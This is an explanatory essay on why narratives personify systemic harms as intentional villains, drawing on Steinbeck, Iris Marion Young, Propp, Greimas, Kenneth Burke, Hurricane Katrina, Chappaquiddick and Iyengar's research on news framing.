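# Why stories personify systemic harms as intentional villains

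## Systemic harms, villains and the question

Many harms arise from the way people, rules and machines interact, without anyone intending them. Examples include housing shortages, unemployment, global warming and many industrial accidents. Stories about these harms, whether in novels, newspapers, speeches or conversation, still tend to name a culprit. Literary theorists, psychologists, sociologists and news researchers have all tried to explain why, and their explanations cover different parts of this tendency.

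John Steinbeck dramatised the habit in chapter 5 of *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), his novel about tenant farmers in the American Dust Bowl who lose their land. San José State University's account of the book attributes their displacement to machinery, drought and foreclosure together. A tractor driver, hired at three dollars a day, stops for lunch beside a tenant's house that stands in his path. The tenant recognises him as a neighbour's son and promises to be at the window with a rifle. The driver answers that killing him would be useless, since another man would be on the tractor long before the tenant was hanged. He says the orders came from the bank. The tenant proposes to shoot its president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank takes its own orders from "the East", which will close it unless the land shows a profit. "Who can we shoot?" the tenant asks, and the driver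 says that maybe there is nobody to shoot. The tenant replies that men made this, unlike lightning or an earthquake, and so can change it.

### What the tenant is looking for

He wants an agent, a being that has goals and acts to reach them. The harm he has met is largely systemic, meaning that it results from the interaction of many people, rules or components and that nobody intended it. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), by the political theorist Iris Marion Young, illustrates the idea with an example that philosophers still use; the Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) opens with it. Sandy, a sales clerk with two children, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building to convert it into condominiums. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but rents near her job are too high and the buses too slow, so she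 spends her savings on a car and finds a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which is usual in that city. She no longer has the money, and she faces homelessness.

Young traces this to the normal conduct of renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and transport planners, many of whom regret the result. Like the tenant, she contrasts the harm with lightning because people cause it. A shortage of affordable housing is the predictable result of people's actions, so Sandy has suffered an injustice rather than bad luck.

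An intended harm is one that an agent foresaw and wanted, as an end or as a means. Foresight alone does not make a harm intended. The Takshashila Institution's *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (2017) adopts the scholar de Zwart's separate category for effects that policymakers anticipate and accept but do not aim for. Everyday usage is looser, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, which summarises the political scientist Deborah Stone's four types of causal story (accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent), puts companies that chose profit over pollution control under "intentional". Under the stricter definition, those companies foresaw the harm but did not intend it unless the pollution itself served their purpose.

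The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar without meaning to. Steinbeck's eviction mixes intended and unintended harm. The owners mean to clear the land, which requires removing the families, so the removal is an intended means to profit. They foresee the hunger that follows but don't intend it, and they mostly dislike it. The driver expects a couple of dollars if he happens to knock in a house where a family has stayed on, which is plainly intended harm. Sandy's case is less mixed, so it is more useful as a standard example.

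Personification means describing something without a mind as if it had goals, feelings or a will. In *The Grapes of Wrath*, the owners' spokesmen personify the bank as a monster that breathes profits and will die if it stops growing. This lets them present themselves as the monster's slaves, who aren't responsible for taking the land. The tenants object that a bank is made of men. They have a point, because a bank has a board that can make decisions and, as Young notes, people can treat a corporation or a government as a single agent when they assign responsibility. Saying that a bank ordered an eviction is therefore often just shorthand, but describing the bank as hungry or afraid is personification.

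A villain is a character who causes the harm in a story and whom the audience can blame for it. In *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, the sociologists Kelly Bergstrand and James Jasper (2018) add two traits, malevolence and strength, and call characters who are malevolent but weak "minions". They argue that villains concentrate blame and turn anxiety into indignation. The tractor driver makes a poor villain because he has no power over the outcome and no particular malice. "The East" has the power, but nobody in the scene can say who it is. A monster makes a better villain than either, and Bergstrand and Jasper allow for villains that resemble beasts or forces of nature and cannot reason.

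### Four things a villain can be

The word covers four quite different figures, and Sandy's story has room for each.

A real culprit is someone who did the harm, or an identifiable part of it. Young insists that the housing market has such culprits. In her view, banks that practise redlining (refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods) and landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment, and a full account of what happens to poor tenants should include them.

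Some stories present a minor contributor to a harm as its main cause. The landlord who sold Sandy's building could have refused to sell, but neither law nor custom required him to, and his refusal would not have eased the city's shortage of affordable flats. A story that casts him as the villain may describe his actions accurately and still overstate how much he contributed to the harm.

An invented culprit either does not exist or did nothing to cause the harm. Suppose a rumour spread during a housing shortage that a secret ring of landlords was keeping flats empty to drive single mothers out of the city. If there were no such ring, this explanation for the shortage would be entirely false.

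The last category is figures of speech that nobody takes literally. Someone who says that the market threw Sandy out is personifying the market, but no listener thinks the market is someone they could find and punish. Calling the bank a monster is a borderline case, because the men who say it half believe it.

These differences decide whether a story misleads, because an audience that is wrong about the cause will usually be wrong about the remedy too. Steinbeck's driver points out that another man would take his seat, which suggests a workable test of whether the harm would continue without the villain. Some families would get mortgages without the redlining bank, but if the landlord who sold were removed, another owner would sell to another developer. The invented ring can't be removed because it doesn't exist. The test doesn't matter for a figure of speech, provided that the audience hears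 it as one.

Even a true accusation can leave a false impression. Young observes that finding one party guilty usually clears the others, which is appropriate for a burglary but not for harm caused by a housing market. *Who's the Villain of This Story?*, from the FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies how people understand social issues, reports from the institute's own research that focusing on individual villains tends to lead people towards individual solutions, such as getting rid of one bad person. It also holds that naming a villain is sometimes necessary. A story with no culprit can mislead too, by making a man-made harm seem natural. Young argues that when people cannot connect an agent to an outcome, they tend to see it as a misfortune to live with rather than an injustice to change.

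### Three claims that are easily confused

Explanations of why stories about systemic harms have villains rest on one or more of three claims: plots require agents, people tend to attribute events to agents, and agents attract public attention. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

*Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, an essay on Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park*, uses narrative theory to explain why storytellers tend to attribute systemic events to someone's intentions. Following the theorist David Herman, it treats narrative as a tool for reasoning about why people act as they do. In a complex system, many agents act at once and affect one another, none has a leading part, and nobody intends the overall pattern. A storyteller who needs a goal is therefore likely to add one. The narrative theorist H. Porter Abbott calls the result "the narrative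 of centralized control", a story which assumes that some guiding entity must be directing the mass of agents.

Theorists do not agree on how strict the requirement is. Brian J. McAllister (2020) contrasts Abbott's position, that nobody can narrate such processes without distorting them, with a different approach he finds in Herman. The essay *Sense and wonder* makes a milder claim, that stories focus on what a system does overall and leave out how its parts produce it. If that is right, a story about a housing crisis does not need a villain but will tend not to explain how the crisis arises. Even if a plot needs agents, none of them has to be wicked. A novel about a flood can follow people who flee, drown and rescue each other without treating the water as a villain.

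Whether people favour agents as causes is a question for psychology, and it doesn't depend on storytelling. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed two principles for how common sense picks out "the" cause from the many conditions of an event. People choose what is abnormal and what somebody did voluntarily. If a man weakens his neighbour's roof knowing that a hurricane is coming, he counts as the cause of the collapse, even though the wind brought the roof down. Andrew Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compared both principles with experiments in psychology and found them well supported.

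That is evidence for a preference for agents, but the principle of abnormality could also explain it. Sandy's trouble comes from everybody behaving normally, and people who look for something abnormal will overlook such causes whether or not they also prefer agents. A culprit may attract them simply because he or she has broken a rule. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) addressed a similar doubt in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* when they asked whether statistical principles could account for a preference for voluntary causes over physical ones.

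Biology offers an example with no villain or moral stake. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live singly until food runs short, then gather and behave as one organism. Biologists wrongly believed that a special "pacemaker" cell set off the gathering. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* retells the story from the recollections of Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the mould with Lee Segel in the late 1960s. The idea felt so natural that biologists kept it despite convincing evidence against it. Because a pacemaker cell has no goals, their preference was for a single controlling cause, which is broader than a preference for agents.

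The claim about attention concerns what newspapers print and what the public notices. Its classic statement comes from two Norwegian peace researchers, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*: the more people can see an event as the doing of specific individuals, the more probable it is that it will become news. They called this "personification", a different use of the word from the one above, since the individuals in question are real and have minds. They offered five explanations for it:

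- a culture that regards people as masters of their own fate
- the reader's need for someone to identify with or against
- the rhythm of the daily paper, since a person can act between one issue and the next and a social structure cannot
- the existing interest of the news in elites
- the methods of reporters, who can build a story about a person on one interview and a photograph but need many interviews and a good deal of data for a story about a structure

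Galtung and Ruge had no data for choosing among these explanations and suspected that they reinforce one another. The choice still matters, because deadlines and cameras could fill the news with agents even if readers had no preference for them. Galtung also didn't think an event needed an agent to become news. When he restated the theory in the TRANSCEND Media Service's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), he kept what he called the compensation hypothesis, that a high score on one news factor may make up for a low score on another. Nobody caused Nelson Mandela's death, but it filled front pages because of who he was. A systemic harm could in principle get attention in a similar way, by being very large or by affecting important people.

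AI systems can cause harm that neither a person nor the system intended. For example, a model may perform worse because the world has changed since its training, or many systems may make the same mistakes on the same cases. Do such failures get less public attention than their damage warrants because they have no villain? And do stories about machines that turn on their makers help correct this or make it worse?

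### The vocabulary of the experiments

Claims about plots rest mainly on reading texts, and claims about attention rest mainly on surveys and counts of news coverage. Most of the evidence about minds comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented story and answer questions about it. Two groups might read the same account of Sandy's eviction, except that in one version the landlord wanted to hurt her. Because participants are assigned to the versions at random, any difference between the groups' answers that is larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the text. These experiments are artificial, however, since judging a paragraph for a researcher is unlike following a real eviction in the news.

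Effect size measures how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it exists. A common version divides the gap between the two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If readers of the spiteful version rate the harm at 5.6 out of 7 on average, the others rate it at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2, the effect size is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. In that case, a randomly chosen reader of the spiteful version will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the landlord's motive made no difference.

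A replication is a repeat of a study with new participants, preferably by other researchers, to see whether it gives the same result. Striking findings from small samples often fail to replicate.

Mediation is a claim about how an effect occurs, for instance that the landlord's spite makes readers angry and their anger makes the harm seem greater. Researchers usually test it by also measuring anger and checking whether the effect of spite shrinks once they control for anger statistically. This is weaker evidence than the experiment provides for the overall effect of spite, because researchers randomly assign which landlord participants read about but not how angry they become. Some readers may become angry because they already think the harm is severe.

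## The villain's role in the structure of plots

The best-known argument that plots require agents comes from the study of folktales. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp compared a hundred fairy tales from Alexander Afanasyev's collection and noticed that the characters vary enormously but their actions repeat. In one tale a tsar gives the hero an eagle that carries him to another kingdom, and in another a sorcerer gives Ivan a little boat that does the same. Propp called such a recurring act a function and defined it by what it contributes to the course of the action, regardless of who performs it. The same act can therefore have different functions. A father's gift of 100 roubles sets later events in motion if the hero uses it to buy a wise cat, but the same sum concludes the tale if he receives it at the end as a reward for bravery.

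Propp counted 31 functions. Few tales have close to all of them, but in the tales he studied they always come in the same order. In the first seven, which set up the trouble, someone leaves home, the hero ignores a warning, and the villain gathers information and deceives the victim. The eighth is the villainy itself. The hero then sets out, passes a test, receives magical help, fights the villain, wins and repairs the harm. He returns home, often with a pursuer behind him. In longer tales an impostor claims the credit, and the hero has to perform a difficult task before people recognise him. They expose and punish the impostor or the villain, and the hero marries and takes the throne.

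Propp also grouped the functions into seven "spheres of action", each of which usually belongs to one character: the villain, the donor of the magical help, the helper, the princess and her father, the dispatcher, the hero and the false hero. The villain's sphere consists of the villainy, the fight with the hero and the pursuit. Whatever does these things is the villain, even if it isn't evil. Propp's examples include a whirlwind that carries off a tsar's daughter and a crane that steals peas. The crane is the stronger example because it is only eating, while the whirlwind in Russian tales is often a spirit with its own palace rather than just wind.

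### Tales that begin with a lack

Nine of Propp's 31 headings mention the villain or an enemy, and he thought villainy exceptionally important because it sets the tale moving. Yet many of his tales start instead with someone lacking something, such as a bride, a magic horse, or enough money to live on. Propp treated this lack as equivalent to villainy, since a hero who has no bride must go looking for one, just as someone must go looking for a bride abducted by a dragon. Every tale in his sample needed one of these two openings.

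A tale that begins with a lack may still bring in a dragon later, but it does not need one. The hero may win his bride by completing a task, such as building a palace overnight, instead of by fighting. The princess who sets the task makes his life difficult without being his enemy. Propp studied one kind of tale from one country, so he could not establish what every plot needs. But he found that even fairy tales, where a villain would seem most necessary, can do without one.

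### Actants and actors

Algirdas Julien Greimas, a Lithuanian linguist who worked in France, adapted Propp's roles to stories in general in *Structural Semantics* (1966). He reduced them to six actants, meaning roles in the structure of a plot that a person, a thing or a force may fill. TECFA's *Actancial model*, a short guide from the University of Geneva's educational technology unit, sets them out on three axes:

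- desire: a subject pursues an object
- transmission: a sender prompts the pursuit, and a receiver is the one for whom the object is wanted
- power: a helper assists the subject, and an opponent gets in the way

Greimas distinguished the actant from the actor who fills it. Several actors can share one actant, as when a whole gang opposes the hero, and one actor can fill several. A hero who seeks a bride for himself is both subject and receiver.

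The opponent in Greimas's actantial model does not need to have a mind. Greimas applied the model to the classical philosopher, who seeks to know the world on behalf of mankind. God is the sender, mind is the helper, and matter, which has no intentions, is the opponent. In his parallel example of a Marxist militant struggling for a classless society, the opponent is a group of people, the bourgeoisie. The theatre scholar Anne Ubersfeld, who adapted the model for the stage, allowed actants to be abstractions and some positions to stay empty.

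Storytellers decide who fills each role, so their casting can reveal where they think power lies. *Actantial analysis* (Wang and Roberts, 2005) examines casting for this purpose in the stories people tell about their own lives. The method also works on stories about public events.

### The 2008 financial crisis told twice

A screenwriter telling the story of the financial crisis through an investigator could pit her against a banker who knowingly sells bad mortgage securities, or against the incentives of the mortgage market.

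| Actant | Banker version | Incentives version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the investigator | the investigator |
| Object | the banker's conviction | a mortgage market that will not fail in the same way |
| Sender | an angry public | an angry public |
| Receiver | families who lost homes and savings | families who might lose them next time |
| Helper | a junior analyst with copied emails | an economist with data on defaults |
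| Opponent | the banker | the way people earned money from loans |

Before the 2008 crash, a mortgage broker typically earned a fee when a borrower signed. The lender soon sold the loan to an investment bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold investors securities backed by the payments. Rating agencies gave most of these securities top grades and collected their fees from the banks that issued them. At each step people made money by passing loans along and expected to lose little if borrowers later stopped paying. After American house prices began to fall in 2006, many borrowers who had counted on refinancing defaulted, and the losses reached banks that had kept or bought the securities. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Hardly anyone in this chain wanted a crash, and many lost money in it.

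In Greimas's model, the opponent can be either a banker or a fee structure, but several of Propp's functions fit only the banker. An investigator can confront a banker but not a fee structure. If she questions the brokers instead, each can truthfully answer that he did what was normal and that a competitor would have made the loan if he hadn't. The tractor driver in *The Grapes of Wrath* gives the same answer.

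The unmasking also disappears, or at least changes. To expose the banker, she has to find something he has hidden. Brokers' fees and the rating agencies' source of income were no secret, so she can discover only their combined effect.

Without a villain, a plot's biggest loss is the defeat. A story with a banker as its villain can end on the day of a guilty verdict. In 2010, Congress told regulators to make firms that package loans keep some of the risk. The regulators finished the rule in 2014 and exempted a large class of safer mortgages. The rule may have done some good, but there was no single moment when everyone involved knew the incentives had been overcome.

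The story that blames bankers for the 2008 financial crisis is partly true. Goldman Sachs paid $550 million in 2010 to settle the US Securities and Exchange Commission's charge that it had misled investors about one mortgage product. But the crisis would still have happened without that product.

### Processes that nobody carries out

A story that puts incentives in the opponent's place still has to follow what they do from scene to scene. H. Porter Abbott argued in "Unnarratable Knowledge" (2003) that some processes contain nothing for a story to follow, and his example was natural selection. Richard Walsh, a literary theorist at the University of York, summarises the argument in *The Force of Fictions* (2011) as being that natural selection offers no agents or purposeful action on which to base a narrative explanation. A gazelle that runs from a lion is acting, but it isn't trying to make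 gazelles faster, and no being does the selecting. Abbott noted that even Charles Darwin and Richard Dawkins sometimes write as if nature or the gene had purposes. They mean it figuratively, but Walsh thinks it significant that they need the figure. In his view, people don't experience an account of change as an explanation unless it includes an agent.

In "Narrative and Emergent Behavior" (2008), Abbott extended the argument to emergent behaviour, meaning unplanned group patterns such as the gathering of slime mould cells. Raipola retells Abbott's main example in *Unnarratable Matter*. *Ambulocetus*, a relative of modern whales, could both walk and swim and lived about 50 million years ago. One can tell the story of a single male who is born, goes hungry, escapes predators, mates and dies, or the story of the lineage, in which one species "evolves into" the next until dolphins appear. But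 one can't tell how the millions of small stories produce the large one.

The mortgage story has a similar gap. A writer can follow one broker through a working day, or report that credit boomed and collapsed. Between those two levels, many thousands of people were responding to one another. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* points out that narrative handles chains of successive actions well but loops of mutual influence badly. A reporter can skip these interactions by writing, in Raipola's example, that "the market" responded with panic.

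According to Raipola, Abbott defines emergence as a kind of complex causality that narrative cannot readily represent, so his argument that emergent behaviour resists narration is partly true by definition. How much of a given event is emergent in this sense remains open. The financial crisis was much less emergent than the evolution of dolphins, because a few dozen large firms mattered a great deal and their executives made decisions in meetings. J. C. Chandor's film *Margin Call* (2011) dramatises such a decision. Over one night, the executives of a fictional investment bank learn that its mortgage assets could sink it, and they resolve to sell them all in the morning before the buyers understand what they are getting. This decision is easy to narrate, but how the whole industry came to hold such assets is much harder, and the film mostly leaves it out.

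Walsh defines narrative more broadly than most theorists do. In *Narrating Complexity* (2018), a collection he edited with the computer scientist Susan Stepney, he describes it as giving meaning to events by putting them in a linear sequence in time, so an account of a solar eclipse would qualify. On this view, agency is an effect of telling things in order. E. M. Forster's miniature story "the king died and then the queen died" states no cause, but readers supply one, perhaps an infection or a conspiracy. Stories also lead up to an ending that gives them their point, and readers easily mistake that ending for something the events were aimed at. If Walsh is right, a story about incentives will tend to make them sound as if they wanted something, but he gives no reason why it should make them sound wicked.

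### Plots without a villain

Many opponents in fiction have no intentions. In *All Is Lost* (2013), also by Chandor, a man sailing alone in the Indian Ocean wakes to find that a drifting shipping container has holed his yacht. He spends the rest of the film patching, pumping and trying to attract passing ships. The plot works without a villain because he wants to live and the water keeps coming in. In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), Captain Ahab believes that the whale that took his leg acted from malice. His first mate, Starbuck, calls it madness to seek revenge on a dumb animal that struck from instinct. The whale would be just as dangerous without the malice Ahab attributes to it.

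Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), a film about a pandemic, keeps some of the plot elements that the incentives version of the financial crisis lost. Scientists defeat the virus with a vaccine, and the last scene provides a kind of unmasking by showing how the outbreak began. A bulldozer fells trees, a disturbed bat drops fruit into a pigsty, and a chef who has handled the infected pig shakes a customer's hand. The bulldozer belongs to the company that employed that customer, the first victim, yet nobody in the sequence means any harm. Tracing a cause can be as satisfying as exposing a culprit, at least when the chain is short enough to film in two minutes. The film still includes a deliberate wrongdoer, a blogger who profits from a fake cure.

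Institutions are harder cases because people run them. In Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* (1853), a lawsuit over an inheritance drags on for generations and ends only when the legal costs have used up the whole estate. Gridley, a farmer ruined by another suit, complains that everybody tells him to blame the system rather than individuals. He refuses, and vows to accuse the individuals face to face before God. Dickens lets the reader sympathise with him while showing that no single lawyer could have stopped the case.

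In Don DeLillo's *White Noise* (1985), the narrator, Jack Gladney, is exposed to a toxic cloud from an industrial accident and becomes obsessed with his own death. He can't fight a cloud, so he in effect needs a villain and goes out to find one. He sets out to murder Willie Mink, who has been supplying Gladney's wife with a drug against the fear of dying, and the attempt ends in farce. In a reading included in Walsh and Stepney's book, Gladney is trying to escape his position as a doomed character by becoming the author of a plot.

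David Simon's television series *The Wire* (2002–2008) comes closest to putting a system on screen. Its sixty episodes follow the police, drug dealers, dockworkers, politicians, teachers and journalists of Baltimore. Some of its murderers are terrifying, but removing them changes little. By the last episode, younger characters have taken over the roles of an armed robber, an addict and an insubordinate detective whom viewers have known since the first season. Simon also shows different institutions responding to the same incentive. Police commanders reclassify crimes to improve their figures, and a former policeman who has become a teacher recognises the practice when his school starts drilling pupils for a test. No scene explains the whole system. Viewers work it out by comparing people who have never met, which gets around Abbott's gap, but slowly. McAllister's *The Rhetoric of Emergence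 in Narrative* also focuses less on whether emergence can be narrated in principle than on how particular works manage it, especially works that combine narrative with lyric and so can present a condition as well as a chain of events.

A few well-known works without villains are enough to refute the claim that plots must have them, though not to show how often storytellers do without them. These works still have opposition, something that stands between a character and what he or she wants. A storyteller can also give that obstacle a mind and make the mind wicked. Both choices are convenient because a single character can then be confronted, unmasked and defeated. Convenience may explain why a screenwriter makes a banker the villain, but it doesn't explain why people trying to account for a real loss so often conclude that somebody intended it.

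## Person or circumstances: Kenneth Burke on explaining disasters

Someone explaining a real event, like a screenwriter, has to choose what to emphasize. The American critic Kenneth Burke thought the options were few and tried to list them. In *A Grammar of Motives*, Burke (1945) held that a full account of why people did something answers five questions: what they did (the act), when and where they did it (the scene), who they were (the agent), what means they used (the agency) and what they wanted (the purpose). A scene can be as small as a room or as large as capitalism. Most writers use "agency" for the capacity to act, but Burke meant a tool or method. His terms resemble Greimas's actants, but they classify explanations of an event rather than roles in a plot.

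Burke gives the example of an adventure story in which a villain has tied up the hero and confined him in a room. With a friend's help, the hero outwits the villain, files through his bonds and escapes. One could attribute the escape to the hero's love of freedom, which is a trait of the agent, or to the scene, since being locked up makes almost anyone think of escaping. One could also stress the friend, the file, or even the villain, without whom there would have been nothing to escape from. None of these explanations is false, but each treats one element of the event as the source of the rest.

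The same thing can also be classified in different ways. War is a scene for the conscript, a means for the government that wages it, and an agent in mythology, where it appears as the war god. Personification often turns a scene into an agent, as with the monster bank in *The Grapes of Wrath*.

### Ratios

Burke called each of the ten possible pairs of these five terms a ratio. Each ratio amounts to a claim that one term determines the other, or at least that the two have to match. In the scene-act ratio, the situation produces the act, as in the military maxim that terrain determines tactics. In the act-agent ratio, the act comes from the person's character, so a wise man acts wisely.

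The choice between explaining an event by the person (the agent) and by the circumstances (the scene) can be political. When the Soviet armies held out against Hitler, a leading American newspaper credited the Russian soldier's devotion to his native soil, which puts the cause in the agent. Explaining it by the scene would have meant giving some credit to the Soviet political and economic system, which was awkward for defenders of capitalism. Burke generalized from such cases that locating the motive in the person draws attention away from the situation, while locating it in the situation protects the person from criticism.

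Burke also allowed a weaker reading, in which a situation selects people instead of changing them. A crisis doesn't make everyone daring, but it gives daring people more to do. Similarly, a mortgage market that pays brokers by the loan can increase careless lending without making any broker careless, because careless brokers do more business.

The rule about protecting the person depends on a distinction between action and motion. For Burke, an act involves consciousness or purpose, so someone who trips over an obstruction has merely moved. The more completely the scene explains what happened, the more the person's behaviour looks like tripping, and the less there is to blame them for.

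### Hurricane Katrina explained twice

Hurricane Katrina hit the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Levees and floodwalls around New Orleans failed in dozens of places, about 80% of the city flooded, and more than a thousand people died across the region. Tens of thousands waited for days in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre, short of food and water. Why were so many people still in the city, and why did help take so long?

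An explanation by scene begins long before the storm. Much of New Orleans stands on drained swamp that has sunk below sea level. Pumps and levees made this land seem safe, so developers built on it and families moved in. The coastal marshes that weaken a storm surge had been shrinking for decades. More than a quarter of the city's households had no car, and the storm came at the end of the month, when people who lived on monthly payments had little money left for petrol or a motel. In this account, people stayed because leaving was hard. Several generations of engineers, legislators and developers share the blame, and each person bears only a little of it. The remedy is stronger flood defences, restored marshes, limits on building and buses for people without cars.

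An explanation by agent involves far fewer people. Michael Brown, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had previously supervised the judges at Arabian horse shows. The mayor, Ray Nagin, did not order everyone to leave until the day before the hurricane arrived, and school buses that could have carried people out stayed parked until the water covered them. President George W. Bush publicly praised Brown while thousands were still waiting for rescue. If these men's failings caused the suffering, the remedy is to replace them with better leaders, and Brown did resign on 12 September.

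The country eventually tried both remedies. Congress required future heads of FEMA to have demonstrated knowledge of emergency management, and the Army Corps of Engineers built new levees, walls, gates and pumps at a cost of about $14.5 billion. A better director could not have kept the floodwalls from failing, though he might have got water to the convention centre sooner. The test of removing the villain therefore has a mixed result here, because the flood would have been the same without Brown but some of the suffering after it would have been avoided.

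An explanation by agent can blame the victims as well as officials. Brown himself told CNN, while people were still stranded, that many of the deaths would be attributable to residents who had ignored the warnings. The line between scene and agent also depends on where the story starts, because, as Burke noted, any act can become part of the situation in which later acts take place. For a family in 2005, the floodwalls were part of the scene. But the Corps had designed some of them after misreading a test in the 1980s, and had not driven the steel sheets beneath them deep enough. Anyone who traces a scene back far enough will find decisions made by people, who usually did not want a flood.

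### When circumstances excuse the powerful

A government can explain its actions by circumstances, using the same reasoning that seems humane when applied to people without cars. One of Burke's examples is the Supreme Court's ruling that wartime powers covered the exclusion of people of Japanese ancestry from the American West Coast. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to protect "must be commensurate with the threatened danger". This wording makes the removal of families seem determined by the danger rather than chosen by officials.

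David Ling, a scholar of rhetoric, found a similar pattern in Senator Edward Kennedy's televised apology after a fatal car crash. On the night of 18 July 1969, Kennedy drove off a bridge on Chappaquiddick, a small island in Massachusetts, and his passenger, Mary Jo Kopechne, died. He took nearly ten hours to report the crash, according to ABC News' *Chappaquiddick* (2009). A week later he pleaded guilty to leaving the scene of an accident and spoke on television that evening. In *A pentadic analysis of senator Edward Kennedy's address*, Ling (1970) argued that Kennedy presented himself as the victim of a scene he could not control.

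The speech offers plenty of support for this. In *Chappaquiddick Address to the People of Massachusetts*, Kennedy (1969) described an unlit road, a narrow bridge without guard rails and the feeling of water entering his lungs. He talked about exhaustion, shock and confused thoughts during the hours when he called nobody, including the thought that a curse might hang over his family. Yet he also called his failure to report the accident "indefensible" and denied that he was trying to shift the blame onto his injuries or onto anyone else. Ling's reading therefore depends on listeners giving more weight to the vivid circumstances than to the plain admission, which is plausible but can't be established by reading the text.

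In the second half of the speech, Kennedy turned to his future and gave the voters a part in it. After mentioning innuendo and whispers, he said that a senator who had lost the public's confidence, "with or without justification", should not stay in office. Ling took this to imply that anyone who wanted him out was the kind of person who believes rumours. *A Rhetorical Examination of Motives*, a summary of Ling's article for students, reports that people in Massachusetts responded favourably, but that in polls close to 90% thought his chances of becoming president had suffered. One reason Ling gives is that a man overwhelmed by extraordinary conditions does not look like someone to put in charge of a crisis. The excuse also hurt Kennedy, then, because it worked by denying that he could act. Ling gives two other reasons: the public knew that advisers had helped to write the speech, and Kennedy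 never explained why he and Kopechne were on that road.

The other published case involves people who were not famous. On 15 November 1988 Karen Wood, a 37-year-old mother of one-year-old twins who had recently moved to Maine, went out behind her house in Hermon wearing white mittens. Donald Rogerson, about 63 yards away with a powerful deer rifle and a telescopic sight, mistook her for a deer and killed her, according to Yankee's *The Killing of Karen Wood*. One grand jury refused to indict him and another did, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal. A trial jury deliberated for nine hours and acquitted him of manslaughter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunter Acquitted in Killing of Woman Mistaken for Deer*.

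Critics had already shown how a speaker can absolve someone by making the scene so dominant that an action is reduced to mere motion. In *Hunting and heritage on trial*, Tonn, Endress and Diamond (1993) argued that the debate over Wood's death also shows the reverse. Emphasizing the scene can also turn a motion into an act, depending on who the person is and how he or she belongs to the place. If woods in deer season explain the shot, Rogerson's mistake is almost like tripping over something. But then Wood ought to have known what season it was, and wearing her mittens becomes a choice. Her husband recalled that Rogerson's side had compared the mittens' pale palms to the underside of a deer's tail (Bangor Daily News, *My wife was killed by a hunter in the Maine woods*, 2018). Some outsiders came to see Maine as a state that blamed shooting victims for their own deaths (Bangor Daily News,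 *Twenty years ago two shots rang out forever altering lives and laws*, 2008).

Even the location was in dispute. Wood's husband placed her in their yard, 130 feet from the house. A former managing editor of the Bangor Daily News wrote in the Sun Journal that her body lay in the woods, well away from the lawn, and that the national networks had got this wrong. The location mattered because it determined whether the hunter had intruded on her yard or she had walked into his territory.

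Rogerson, a supermarket produce manager, was not powerful in the way Kennedy was, but he had standing among local hunters, and the other party in the dispute was a newcomer who was now dead. Explaining the death by circumstances helped him, but it did not prevent change. Legislators later passed a law on how clearly hunters must identify a target before they fire, which applies to every hunter and does not depend on blaming a villain.

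### Single cases and general conditions in the news

A storyteller usually has to show what a bad condition does through its effects on particular people. Burke saw that this makes it difficult for novelists to indict a social system. If terrible working conditions brutalise people, the characters ought to be brutal, and readers may then decide they are not worth saving.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a related problem in television news. His *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) distinguished episodic reports, which present an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic ones, which present it through trends, statistics and background. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family that cannot pay for heating, and a thematic one might explain why the poverty rate has risen. He found that most coverage was episodic, according to the summary in the FrameWorks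 Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017).

For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an early version of this research, Iyengar (1989) recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, who filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it, which is useful because someone can blame a flood on nature and still expect the government to deal with it. The book added unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales.

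After thematic reports on poverty, viewers tended to blame society, for example economic conditions or failed government programmes, but they more often held poor people responsible after episodic reports, which focus on single cases. Iyengar (1996) concluded in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on single cases leads viewers to explain problems such as poverty and terrorism through individuals, and makes it harder to hold political leaders to account. In the poverty reports, the individual whom viewers blame is the person who suffers rather than a villain. By this logic, footage of a New Orleans family on a roof could make viewers wonder why the family had stayed.

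The effect did not appear for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy and the government whichever kind of report they saw, perhaps because they already thought of it as a general condition. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, describe Iyengar's results on crime, poverty and unemployment as pointing in the predicted direction without reaching statistical significance. That is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's own summaries, in which poverty is a leading example, but it is a good reason not to assume the effect holds for all news. They also relay an objection from Dhavan Shah and colleagues that an episodic report differs from a thematic one in two ways at once. It covers a specific instance instead of a lasting problem, and it stresses an individual's situation instead of society's. These don't have to go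 together, since a report on one flood can focus entirely on the levees.

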